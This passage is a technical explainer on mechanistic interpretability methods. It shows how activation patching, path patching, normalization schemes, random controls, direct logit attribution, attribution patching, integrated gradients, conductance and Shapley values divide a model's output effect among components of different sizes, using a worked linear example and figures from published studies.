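Freezing later components prevents their effects from also being credited to an earlier component, but the result still depends on the rest of the model. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three name movers and repeated path patching with the same prompts and measurement, the eight backup heads now had strong direct effects on the logits.

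Patching can also miss the effects of small components, as in the earlier example where a later component needed any six of 12 heads. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem for identical components that decide the output by majority vote. Freezing the other components while patching one does not reveal its effect, because the frozen components' votes still decide the output.

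Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to test any set of routes from the input to the output. They applied it to induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence, in a two-layer model without MLPs. They kept only the routes in the simplest explanation of this behaviour and replaced the activations on all other routes into the induction heads with activations from another text. The simplest explanation accounted for 28.2 per cent of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss and left out many routes that mattered collectively. Including routes through more of the first-layer heads raised the figure to 48.6 per cent. Their final version, which also covered longer repeated sequences and a tendency to repeat earlier words, reached 73.5 per cent.

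Testing every route is rarely possible. A route can either pass through each part of a transformer layer or follow the residual stream around it, so two parts in sequence give four routes. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a route can pass through one of 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP or around it. This gives 26 options per layer and 26¹² (about 95 quadrillion) routes through the 12-layer model, before counting token positions. Path patching between pairs of heads is manageable because each test combines many of these routes, but a researcher still has to choose which combinations to test.

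### Matching the experiment to the question

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) separates three questions about a head: what its output represents, whether restoring it makes the right answer more likely, and whether removing a group of such heads changes behaviour. Comparing a head with the residual state that contains its output requires similar care. The table uses the earlier linear example, in which the state after layer 1 is a sum that includes the outputs of heads A and C. All the experiments use denoising at the final position.

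| Question | Experiment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| How much does A affect the answer by any route? | Patch A and let everything later recompute | 6 |
| How much does A itself write towards the answer? | Exchange A's output in the final stream | 2 |
| How much does A contribute through the MLP? | Patch the path from A to the MLP | 4 |
| How much does the whole state affect the answer? | Patch the state and let everything later recompute | 7 |
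| How much of the state's effect needs no further processing? | Patch the state with later components frozen | 3 |
| How much does the state carry besides A's output? | Patch the state but keep A's part of it corrupted | 1 |

Head A accounts for 6 of the state's total effect of 7, and for 2 of its direct effect of 3. Comparing A's direct effect of 2 with the state's total effect of 7 would suggest that most of the state's effect comes from elsewhere, when only 1 unit does. In this linear model, subtracting 6 from 7 gives the same result as the last experiment. In a real model, interactions can make the results differ, so measuring what else the state carries requires running that experiment.

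## Does dividing an effect by the size of the component or the change make it comparable?

Recovery already divides each effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which puts different prompts and models on one scale. An effect of 2 is a recovery of 0.25 if the gap is 8, and 0.8 if the gap is 2.5. But all the components in one experiment share the same gap, so dividing by it leaves the ratio between any two effects unchanged. In the linear example, patching the stream after layer 2 had an effect of 8 and patching head A had an effect of 6. Their recoveries, 1 and 0.75, have the same ratio, even though the stream patch replaces much more of the model's state.

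Researchers have also tried to correct for size by dividing each effect by the size of the component, by making every patch the same size, or by comparing each effect with that of a random change of equal size.

### Dimensions and parameters

Suppose the model in the linear example had the dimensions of GPT-2 small, and patching one neuron in its MLP had an effect of 0.5 (an invented figure). The table shows each effect divided by the number of values at that site, and then by the number of weights (ignoring biases).

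| Component | Effect | Dimensions | Effect per dimension | Weights | Effect per million weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after layer 2 | 8 | 768 | 0.010 | none of its own | undefined |
| Head A | 6 | 64 | 0.094 | 196,608 | 31 |
| MLP of layer 2 | 4 | 768 | 0.005 | 4,718,592 | 0.8 |
| One neuron | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1,536 | 326 |

Dividing each effect by the component's number of dimensions reverses the order of the stream, the head and the neuron. The neuron then scores 48 times as high as the stream. The stream patch would need an effect of 384 to match it, but its effect is always equal to the gap of 8 because the patch restores the clean output exactly. The division therefore replaces an automatic bias towards large components with an automatic bias towards small ones.

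A score per dimension is a poor summary when a few dimensions contribute far more than the rest, as is usually the case in trained models. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured direct contributions in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture. Of its 46,080 neurons and attention channels (the individual dimensions of a head's output), 53 typically carried 90 per cent of the net contribution to a prediction. On average, each of those 53 contributed about 780 times the mean over all components.

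The effects of individual parameters are just as uneven. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling 24 normalization parameters in the language model RoBERTa raised its loss almost fourfold, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen parameters had almost no effect. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) describes single parameters whose removal makes a model's predictions worse by orders of magnitude. The average effect per parameter is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular parameter, and a large component can have a low average because most of its parameters are unimportant for the task.

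The number of dimensions also depends on where a researcher measures the component. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches each head before its output matrix, which in GPT-2 small converts 64 numbers into the 768 that the head adds to the stream. Patching the head after this matrix has the same effect, because the same 64 numbers always produce the same 768. But dividing by 768 instead of 64 would lower head A's score per dimension from 0.094 to 0.008, below the stream's.

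The same problem affects searches that limit how many components they may select. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched for sets of heads and neurons that together have a large effect. When they pooled both kinds, the search chose almost only neurons. They attribute this to the neurons' much stronger combined effect and to there being far more of them (24,576 neurons and 384 heads in GPT-2 Medium). They counted the MLPs' output dimensions as neurons, with 1,024 in each of 24 layers. Counting hidden units instead would give 98,304 neurons.

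Yan and colleagues then treated all the neurons in a layer as one component. With a limit of ten components in LLaMA-13B, the search selected eight heads and two whole MLPs. This mixture is more useful, but it depends on counting a whole MLP as equal to one head. In Oskin's results, a similar choice, counting whole heads instead of channels, reduced the 53 components to 24 and raised attention's apparent share from 27 to 45 per cent, with the same model and predictions.

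Effect per dimension can help someone who wants to change the output by editing as few numbers as possible, but it doesn't measure how important a component is to the model.

### Making every patch the same size

Patching can change two components by very different amounts even when they have the same number of dimensions. The clean and corrupted states may be almost identical at one component and far apart at the other. Patching the second component then makes a larger change, which may be enough to produce a larger effect.

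Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, removed this difference in a study of Qwen3-32B. They collected 72 cases in which rewording a multiple-choice question turned a correct answer into a wrong one. At the last token of the reworded question, they moved the residual state towards its value for the original question. The direction of the patch was specific to each layer, but its norm (the length of the vector) was the same at all six layers they tested:

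$$v_l = \tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\min}\,\frac{c_l}{\lVert c_l\rVert}, \qquad c_l = h_l^{\text{original}} - h_l^{\text{reworded}}$$

Here $D_{\min}$ is the smallest of the six distances $\lVert c_l\rVert$. The table gives the average increase in the correct option's logit relative to the strongest wrong option's.

| Layer | 40 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.155 | 0.269 | 0.465 | 0.417 |

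The smallest distance was at layer 40 in all 72 cases, so the patch there covered exactly half the distance to the original state. In another experiment on 72 cases chosen in the same way, Hu and colleagues also covered half the distance at layer 54, without matching norms, and the improvement was 2.153. The improvement at layer 54 is therefore about 94 times that at layer 40 when each patch covers half its own distance, and about 20 times when the patches have equal norms. The larger distance at layer 54 accounts for the remaining factor of 4.6.

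Hu and colleagues conclude that the model is most sensitive to this correction around layer 54. They point out that a general tendency for later layers to be easier to patch would not explain the lower value at layer 56. The experiment measures the effect of a fixed amount of change, not how much the model normally relies on a site. A very sensitive site can hardly differ between two ordinary prompts, and it then contributes little to the difference between their outputs. Equalizing the norms also leaves the other positions unchanged, so later heads can still attend to the reworded question after a patch at layer 40.

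Changes of equal norm may not affect the model equally. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the residual stream's norm tends to grow with depth because each layer adds to it. A change of length 10 is 10 per cent of a state of length 100 but only 2.5 per cent of a state of length 400. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) adds that normalization shrinks a fixed change more when the stream's norm is larger. This could explain part of the fall from layer 54 to layer 56, and matching changes as a percentage of the state's norm might produce a different ranking.

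Hu and colleagues compared the same kind of unit at six depths. Units of different kinds are even harder to compare because their activations have different scales. The next table adds invented norms to the earlier example. Each norm measures the size of a change where it enters the residual stream.

| Component | Effect | Norm of the change | Effect per unit of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after layer 2 | 8 | 20 | 0.4 |
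| Head A | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
| One neuron | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The head now ranks first. But suppose the neuron's activation changed by 0.1 and its output weights multiplied this by 5. The neuron's effect per unit of change in its activation is then 5, so it ranks first instead. Comparisons between different components should therefore measure every change in the stream. Even then, matching the size of the stream's patch would mean changing the neuron's activation by 40 times the normal amount, which could put the model in a state that never occurs in practice. Hu and colleagues avoided this by making every patch half as long as the smallest of the six distances.

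*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adjusts for how often a component matters as well as for scale. It divides the attribution from one part of a model to another by the source's total causal importance across the dataset, which is similar to averaging only over the inputs where the source is active, and by the typical size of the target's activation. Suppose one component adds 2 to the logit difference on 1 per cent of prompts and another adds 0.1 on all of them. The second has the larger average effect (0.1 against 0.02), but the first has 20 times the effect when it is active.

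### What should be equal?

Even when two patches change the same component, there are several ways to make them equally strong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, studied patches along a fixed group of sparse autoencoder directions. They used two methods to calculate how far to move along each direction, which gave patches of different size and shape. They then rescaled one patch to match the other and checked whether the effects agreed.

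In one test, 304 patches in Llama-3.1-8B moved the model's preference between "is" and "are". When a reference patch and its matched version had the same total norm across all positions, their effects differed by 0.181 logits on average. When they changed the model's whole next-token distribution by the same amount, the difference was only 0.021. The reference patch changed the preferred answer in 175 cases, and the version with equal total norm failed to change it in 11 of these. The version with an equal change in the output agreed with the reference in all 304 cases.

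Matching the two patches' change in the output did not always give the closest agreement. On 24 examples with "himself" and "herself", the average difference was 0.085 when the patches had equal total norm, 0.047 when they changed the output equally, and 0.012 when they had equal norm at each position. The patches pointed in nearly the same direction but divided their strength differently between positions, which a single total does not show.

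Matching the output is also partly circular, because the next-token distribution includes the two answers that define the effect. When Zhang and colleagues excluded those answers from the matching, agreement for "is" and "are" was still better than with no rescaling, but agreement for "himself" and "herself" was worse. They treat output matching as a way to diagnose remaining differences. It would be a poor way to rank components of different sizes, because it would remove much of the difference in effect that the ranking is supposed to measure.

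### Random changes of the same size

A random control shows how much of an effect could come from disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction. In the experiment that covered half the distance at layer 54, Hu and colleagues also tried random changes of the same norm. These improved the correct option's margin by 0.013 on average and corrected 2.8 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 2.153 and 51.4 per cent for the real patch. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

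Okamoto and Sarti used the same control for their sweep over conversations. Random vectors of equal norm produced no comparable rise with depth, so the size of the change to the later layers probably doesn't explain their curve on its own.

The ratio of a component's effect to this control can't be compared across sizes, because a random direction is less likely to matter in a larger space. Suppose the output responds to only one direction in a component with $d$ dimensions. A random change of the same norm then has a typical effect $1/\sqrt{d}$ times as large as a change along that direction. A patch along that direction would have about 28 times the control's effect in a 768-dimensional stream and 8 times in a 64-dimensional head. For a single neuron, the random change can only raise or lower the activation by the same amount as the patch, so the ratio is 1 however important the neuron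 is.

Random changes can also do harm, as when Hu and colleagues applied them at an earlier layer of Gemma 4 31B and strongly disrupted answers that had been correct. A real patch may therefore outperform this kind of control only because it keeps the model closer to its usual states. A stricter control uses naturally occurring changes. In a later experiment on the attention output of layer 54 in Qwen, Hu and colleagues compared each question's own patch with patches of the same norm from other questions that had the same correct letter. The questions' own patches corrected 16 of 37 wrong answers (43 per cent), the borrowed patches corrected 10 of 148 (7 per cent), and random directions corrected none of 148. Promoting a particular letter might therefore explain part of a patch's effect, but it does not explain most of it.

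The baseline was much higher in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026), where patching in random noise corrected 20.5 per cent of failures in Qwen2.5-14B. The failures were on questions that the model answered correctly until typos or similar errors appeared in the text. Restoring the clean state at one layer at a time corrected 73.1 per cent of these failures in the first third of the layers, 71.1 per cent in the middle third and 42.3 per cent in the last third. Labiosa and colleagues acknowledge that the noise result makes the size of the effects harder to interpret.

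They also measured a ceiling by patching all layers, which corrected 85.0 per cent. If the random baseline is the same at every depth, each result can be placed between this floor and ceiling:

$$\frac{73.1-20.5}{85.0-20.5}\approx 0.82, \qquad \frac{42.3-20.5}{85.0-20.5}\approx 0.34$$

After the adjustment, the first third of the layers scores 2.4 times as high as the last third, up from 1.7 times before. The raw percentages understated this ratio because both included failures that a random patch could also correct.

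### Random sets of components

For a set of heads or neurons, a natural control is a random set of the same size. Oskin found that a typical prediction in the GPT-2-style model needed 13 components. Removing them changed the answer, while removing 13 at random did not. This control matches the number of components, but components of the same kind can also differ in how strongly they write to the stream.

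*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) zeroed a group of heads involved in both lying and agreeing with a user's mistakes, and measured the change in logit difference. It compared this change with the effect of zeroing the same number of random heads, and with the effect of zeroing random heads whose output matrices had the same norms as those of the original group.

| Model | Selected heads | Random heads, same number | Random heads, same output norms |
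|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.91 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8.47 | 0.73 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

In Mistral, the selected heads had 45 times the effect of the same number of random heads, but only about 1.5 times the effect of heads with equally large output matrices. Most of their apparent advantage over random heads could therefore come from how strongly they write. In Gemma, the selected heads had a large advantage over both control groups. The norm of a head's output matrix is only a rough guide to how strongly the head writes on a particular prompt, so heads matched by norm may still differ in strength.

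Depth also matters, because late components tend to affect the output more directly. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) therefore compared each selected set with five random sets that had the same number of components in each layer. If a selected set were no different from the random ones, it would still have the largest effect of the six in one comparison out of six, so strong evidence requires more random sets.

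Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such comparisons into statistical tests. The circuit hypothesis holds that language models carry out particular tasks with small subnetworks. Their sufficiency test works as follows:

1. Run the proposed circuit with everything outside it replaced, and measure the average squared difference between its score on the task and the full model's.
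2. Build 100 random circuits of a chosen size from random paths through the model, and measure the same difference for each.
3. Count how many random circuits match the model less closely than the proposed one.
4. Test whether this count is too high to be consistent with a true rate of 90 per cent or less.

At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the proposed circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 random ones.

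The test is harder when the random circuits include more of the model. The circuit for the Mary-and-John task and a circuit that completes a range of years both matched the full model significantly better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. Two circuits from small models, one that continues repeated sequences and one that completes Python documentation, significantly outperformed random circuits with 30 per cent of the connections. Because these random circuits were larger than the circuits being tested, the results are stronger evidence than outperforming random circuits of equal size would be.

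Shi and colleagues also removed each proposed circuit and compared the damage with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. When the random circuits came only from the rest of the model, removing the proposed circuit did significantly more damage in all four cases. When they could include parts of the proposed circuit, the Python circuit no longer passed this test.

When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with values from altered prompts, removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the Mary-and-John circuit or only the year circuit. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros. A larger intervention can therefore do less damage than a smaller one inside it, so a larger random set is not necessarily a harder control.

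Comparing an effect with the effects of similar random sets of components makes it easier to interpret. For a set of five heads, an effect of 0.4 might be remarkable if similar random sets average 0.01, and unremarkable if they average 0.35. But the result is relative to those random sets. If a head has a larger effect than 99 per cent of other heads, and an MLP has a larger effect than 90 per cent of other MLPs, these percentages do not show which of the two has the larger effect.

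### Choosing a normalization

| Normalization | Question it answers | Remaining problem when sizes differ |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the gap between runs | What share of the difference does the patch restore? | A larger component may include the work of many smaller ones |
| Divide by dimensions or weights | How much effect does each replaced number or weight have on average? | The count depends on where the researcher measures, and the average favours small components |
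| Use changes of equal norm | How sensitive is the output to a fixed amount of change here? | Ordinary prompts may change the components by very different amounts |
| Compare with random directions | Does the direction of the change matter? | Random directions are a weaker control in larger components |
| Compare with random sets of equal size | Does this set matter more than a typical set of the same kind? | Sets of equal number can differ in strength and depth |

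None of these methods removes the double counting in the linear example. Dividing head A's effect by 64 and the MLP's by 768, or dividing each effect by the norm of its change, rescales the overlap between the effects but doesn't assign it to either component.

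## Do attributions that sum to the total effect solve the problem?

Another approach starts from the total effect and divides it among the components, so that no part of it counts twice. An attribution is a set of scores $a_i$, one for each component, and it is complete if the scores add up to the whole difference between the runs:

$$\sum_i a_i = LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}$$

In research on how to share costs fairly, the usual name for this property is efficiency, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes.

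Patching components one at a time does not give a complete attribution. In the linear example, the separate effects (6 for head A, 4 for the MLP and 1 each for heads B and C) sum to 12 instead of 8.

Completeness is easy to achieve and means little on its own. Multiplying all four effects by 8/12 makes them sum to 8, but it also lowers B and C from 1 to 0.67, even though their effects don't overlap with any others. Assigning all 8 units to head C would also sum to 8. How a method divides the total matters more than whether the parts sum to it, and the main methods divide it differently.

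### Direct logit attribution

The simplest rule follows from the final residual state being a sum. Let $c_i$ be the vector that component $i$ writes at the last position, $u$ the difference between the output weights of the right and wrong answers, and $\sigma$ the divisor in the final normalization. Then

$$LD = \sum_i \frac{u \cdot c_i}{\sigma} + \text{constant}$$

Direct logit attribution gives each component its own term in this sum. A component's share of the gap is its term in the clean run minus its term in the corrupted run. In the linear example, the shares are 2 for A, 1 for B, 1 for C and 4 for the MLP, which sum to 8.

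The constant comes from bias terms, which do not depend on the prompt, and it can be large. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda reports that the bias in GPT-2 small's final normalization favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, when the total logit difference is about 3. The constant cancels when a researcher subtracts one run from the other, but an explanation of a single run has to include it.

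The divisor $\sigma$ causes more trouble because it can differ between runs. Suppose a component writes 6 towards the answer in both runs, and $\sigma$ is 2 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. The component's term falls from 3 in the corrupted run to 2 in the clean run, so its share of the gap is −1 even though its output is the same. Using one divisor for both runs gives the component a share of 0, but the shares then sum to the gap only if the real divisor was also the same in both runs. Direct logit attribution is therefore usefully complete only once the normalization is fixed.

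With that condition, the method handles components of different sizes well. A layer's attention output contributes exactly the sum of what its heads contribute, and an MLP contributes the sum of what its neurons contribute, so a researcher can split or merge components without changing any total.

The drawback is that components get no credit for what later components do with their output. Head A's share is 2, although its total effect is 6. The S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small would rank low for the same reason.

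### Attribution patching

Nanda's attribution patching does give credit for later work, by estimating the total effect of each patch. It relies on the gradient, which is the rate at which the logit difference changes as an activation changes. For a component with activation $a$, the estimate is

$$(a^{\text{clean}} - a^{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial LD}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

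The clean run, the corrupted run and one backward pass through the corrupted run are enough to estimate the effect of every patch in the model. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching each head of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt.

The estimate adds up the contributions of individual numbers, so the estimate for a layer's attention output is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for a head at all positions is the sum of its estimates at each position. Nanda points out that estimates for heads in different layers do not add up this way, because the later head may respond to the earlier one. In the linear example the gradients are exact, so attribution patching gives the same 6, 4, 1 and 1 as ordinary patching, which again sum to 12.

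Even within a layer, the estimates for the parts add up to the estimate for the whole because the method leaves out interactions, so their sum may differ from the whole's real effect. If two heads supply the inputs $a$ and $b$ to the AND and OR gates, patching both heads has an effect of 1 on either gate. The AND gate computes $ab$, and both gradients are 0 at the corrupted values, so the estimates sum to 0. The OR gate computes $a + b - ab$, and its estimates are 1 each, so they sum to 2.

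Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for heads, parts of heads such as queries and keys, and most attention and MLP outputs, but poorly for whole residual states and the first MLP, which seems to act as an extension of the embedding.

Normalization is one reason for the failure on residual states. Suppose that the final state has two coordinates, one in the direction of the answer and one in an unrelated direction. It is (−3, 4) in the corrupted run and (3, 4) in the clean run, and the model divides each state by its length, which is 5 in both cases. Leaving aside a constant factor, the logit difference goes from −0.6 to 0.6, so the patch has an effect of 1.2. At the corrupted state, the gradient in the direction of the answer is

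$$\frac{4^2}{5^3} = 0.128$$

Multiplying this by the change of 6 gives an estimate of 0.77, which is about a third too low. For a patch that moves the first coordinate only from −3 to −2.7, the estimate is 0.038 and the real effect is 0.041, an error of about 5 per cent.

Nanda had expected the method to be nearly perfect for residual states close to the output, where the rest of the model is almost linear, but found that normalization made it inaccurate there. One possible fix is to treat the normalization divisor as a constant. In the example above, this gives 6/5 = 1.2, which is exactly right because the two states have the same length. Nanda thinks this fix is sound as long as the model does not use normalization as part of its computation.

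The size of the error therefore depends on the size of the component. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a tenfold ratio between gradient-based scores for the residual stream and those for attention or MLPs, but this ratio is uncertain because gradient-based estimates are least reliable for whole residual states.

A later version of the method, AtP\*, corrected two sources of error for small components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for important components that attribution patching had missed in the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. Their two corrections work as follows:

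- A head's attention weights hardly respond to small changes when they are close to 0 or 1, so the gradient there is nearly zero even if a full patch would change them a lot. AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly when it estimates a patch to a query or key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model.
- A component's direct effect may nearly cancel its effect through later layers. If these are 10 and −9.5, the total is 0.5, but an error of 5 per cent in the second figure reduces the estimate to 0.025. AtP\* repeats the calculation while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, then averages the absolute values of the results.

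The second correction makes the method better at finding components, but it uses absolute values, which do not sum to a group's combined effect. If one head adds 4 and another subtracts 3, their absolute scores sum to 7 instead of 1. Kramár and colleagues wanted a list of components to check with real patches, so a false alarm would do little harm. They reported attention components and neurons separately because they expected effect sizes to differ across granularities. They did not test whole layers or residual states, which are few enough to patch directly.

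### Integrated gradients

A gradient at one point fails when the model responds differently further along. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient over the whole distance between a baseline and the input. They developed the method, integrated gradients, for features such as pixels, but it works for any set of activations. With the corrupted run as the baseline, the attribution to activation $i$ is

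$$IG_i = (a_i^{\text{clean}} - a_i^{\text{corrupted}})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial LD}{\partial a_i}\Big(a^{\text{corrupted}} + \alpha\,(a^{\text{clean}} - a^{\text{corrupted}})\Big)\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the activations move together in a straight line from their corrupted to their clean values. In practice, a computer takes 20 to 300 steps along the line.

An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows the benefit. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the gradient at the input is 0, so a method that uses only that gradient assigns $x$ an attribution of 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope between the baseline and the input, which is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, and multiplies that average of 0.5 by the distance of 2. The result is 1, the full change in the output.

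The method is complete because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each step, the change in the logit difference is the sum of the changes due to each activation. Adding up an activation's changes over all the steps gives its attribution, so the attributions sum to the full gap.

Integrated gradients gives each head 0.5 for both the AND gate described above and the OR gate. Denoising a single head has no effect on the AND gate but the full effect on the OR gate. The attributions sum to the total effect in both cases, but they don't show this difference in how the heads interact.

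### One total for every cut

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients from inputs to hidden neurons. They called the result conductance and described it as the flow of attribution through a neuron. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified the formula and showed that conductance is a form of integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer.

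The derivation takes three steps:

1. Choose a set of hidden activations $y_1, \dots, y_n$ that form a cut, so that the input affects the output only through them.
2. Move the input gradually from its corrupted to its clean value. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate
$$\frac{dLD}{d\alpha} = \sum_j \frac{\partial LD}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{dy_j}{d\alpha}$$
3. Define the conductance of $y_j$ as the integral of its own term, and add up the terms:
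$$\sum_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial LD}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{dy_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha = LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}$$

This argument holds for any cut, so the conductances at each cut sum to the full gap. Dhamdhere and colleagues state the result for any single hidden layer. In a transformer, the complete residual stream at all positions is a cut, but the heads of one layer are not, because the residual stream carries information past them.

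The linear example can be cut at two points. Just before the MLP in layer 2, the state differs between the runs only in the contributions of A, B and C. Their conductances are 6, 1 and 1, since the MLP's later effect counts towards A. After layer 2, the state also includes the MLP's output, and the conductances are 2 for A, 1 for B, 1 for C and 4 for the MLP. Each set sums to 8, so the two together sum to 16.

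Adding the scores from both cuts gives 16 units because it counts the same 8 twice. A's score falls from 6 at the first cut to 2 at the second because the 4 units that pass through the MLP are now credited to it. The second set of scores is identical to the direct logit attribution, which amounts to taking the last possible cut.

Comparing scores from different depths therefore brings back the double counting that completeness was supposed to prevent. Adding A's 6 from the first cut to the MLP's 4 from the second gives 10 units of credit to two components whose joint effect is 6. Comparisons within a single cut avoid this error. Dhamdhere and colleagues define the conductance of a group in one layer as the sum over its neurons, so the scores of groups of different sizes in that layer are parts of the same total.

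Scores that are complete at a cut also may not predict the effect of patching only some of its members. Shrikumar and colleagues tested this on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They reset the 10 per cent of neurons whose activations differed most from the baseline, and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance, which is complete, and 255.3 for the gradient multiplied by the change in activation, which is not. The default version of DeepLIFT, which is also complete, had an error of 145.7. They warn that conductance and the gradient method may not perform equally well on other networks, but this result shows that a correct total need not improve the predictions for a subset.

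### The path decides the shares

The straight line is only one path from the corrupted to the clean activations. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates that every path between the two gives a complete attribution. Different paths can divide the total differently.

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line between them, the first number is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. If the first number instead rises to 1 before the second leaves 0, the output changes only when the second rises, so the second gets all the credit. If the second number rises before the first, the first gets all the credit. Averaging these two orders gives each number 0.5.

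Sundararajan et al. (2017) consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one attribution over another when both sum to the same total. They still argue for the straight-line path used by integrated gradients, because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable variables equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give other sets of conditions that single out integrated gradients. Researchers who accept those conditions have a reason to use the method that completeness, the requirement that attributions sum to the total effect, does not provide on its own.

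### Shapley values

Averaging over all the orders in which components could change gives the Shapley value. It comes from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, give the standard formula. For $n$ components, with $E(S)$ as the effect of patching the set $S$ together, the share of component $i$ is

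$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(E(S \cup \{i\}) - E(S)\big)$$

We can get the same number by patching the components one at a time and averaging how much component $i$ adds over all possible orders. Every order ends with all the components patched, so the gains in each order sum to the total effect, and so do their averages.

In the linear example, B and C always add 1. A adds 6 if we patch it before the MLP, but only 2 if we patch it afterwards, because the MLP's clean output is already in place. A's share is therefore (6 + 2)/2 = 4. The MLP adds 4 if we patch it before A and nothing if we patch it afterwards, so its share is 2. The table compares these shares with the other methods' results.

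| Method | A | B | C | MLP | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching or attribution patching | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Direct logit attribution | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Conductance just before the MLP | 6 | 1 | 1 | not in this cut | 8 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Direct logit attributions and Shapley values both sum to the total effect, but direct logit attribution makes the MLP twice as important as A, and the Shapley value reverses that ratio. They disagree about the 4 units that need both components. Direct logit attribution assigns these to the component that writes them, while the Shapley value divides them equally.

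The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the components involved. A component's share is its separate effect, plus half of each interaction with one other component, a third of each three-way interaction it is part of, and so on. A's share is 6 − 4/2 = 4, and the MLP's is 4 − 4/2 = 2.

The result also depends on what happens to components outside the set. In the figures above, the MLP recomputes when A changes. If the researcher instead freezes the MLP at its corrupted value until it is added to the set, A always adds 2 and the MLP always adds 4, and the Shapley values match the direct logit attribution.

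Merrick and Taly compared methods that all use Shapley values and differ only in where they take the values of missing features from. They applied them to a toy hiring model that returns 1 only if an applicant is both male and good at lifting, so the two features play identical roles. For an applicant with both features, one common method gave 0.028 to being male and 0.472 to lifting, while another gave 0.375 to each. In activation patching, the corrupted prompt supplies the replacement values, so changing it can change the shares.

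Sundararajan and colleagues also raise the concern that most of the sets $S$ mix values from the two inputs in combinations the network may never have encountered in training. For heads, a Shapley value would average over many states in which some heads' outputs come from one prompt and the rest from the other.

### Merging components changes their share

For comparisons across granularity, the most serious weakness is that the shares can change when a researcher redraws the boundaries between components. Suppose that patching any one of three redundant units produces an effect of 6, and that patching more of them adds nothing. The first unit in any patching order gets all 6, and each unit comes first in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 2. If the researcher treats two of the units as a single component, there are only two components, and each comes first in half of the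 orders and gets 3. The merged pair's share is now less than the 4 its members had between them, and the third unit's share has risen from 2 to 3 without any change to the model.

Interactions between two components cannot cause this. If the two merge, the new component receives both halves of their interaction, and if one of them merges with something else, the new component receives that one's half. Merging two members of a three-way interaction, however, reduces their joint share from two thirds to one half. The three redundant units have a three-way interaction of 6, so merging two of them reduces the pair's share from 4 to 3, which accounts for the missing 1.

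The linear example has only one interaction, between A and the MLP, so merging its components doesn't change the totals. A real model has many more interactions. Of the 4,095 terms for one layer of GPT-2 small, 12 describe single heads, 66 describe pairs, and the other 4,017 involve three or more heads.

Regrouping components can change their attributions a lot when one type of component has many more units than another. Suppose that any one of 12 heads, or a single MLP, can produce the whole effect. If these are treated as 13 components, each gets 1/13 of the total, so the heads together get 92 per cent. If the heads are instead treated as one attention block, the block and the MLP get 50 per cent each, and the attributions still sum to the total effect.

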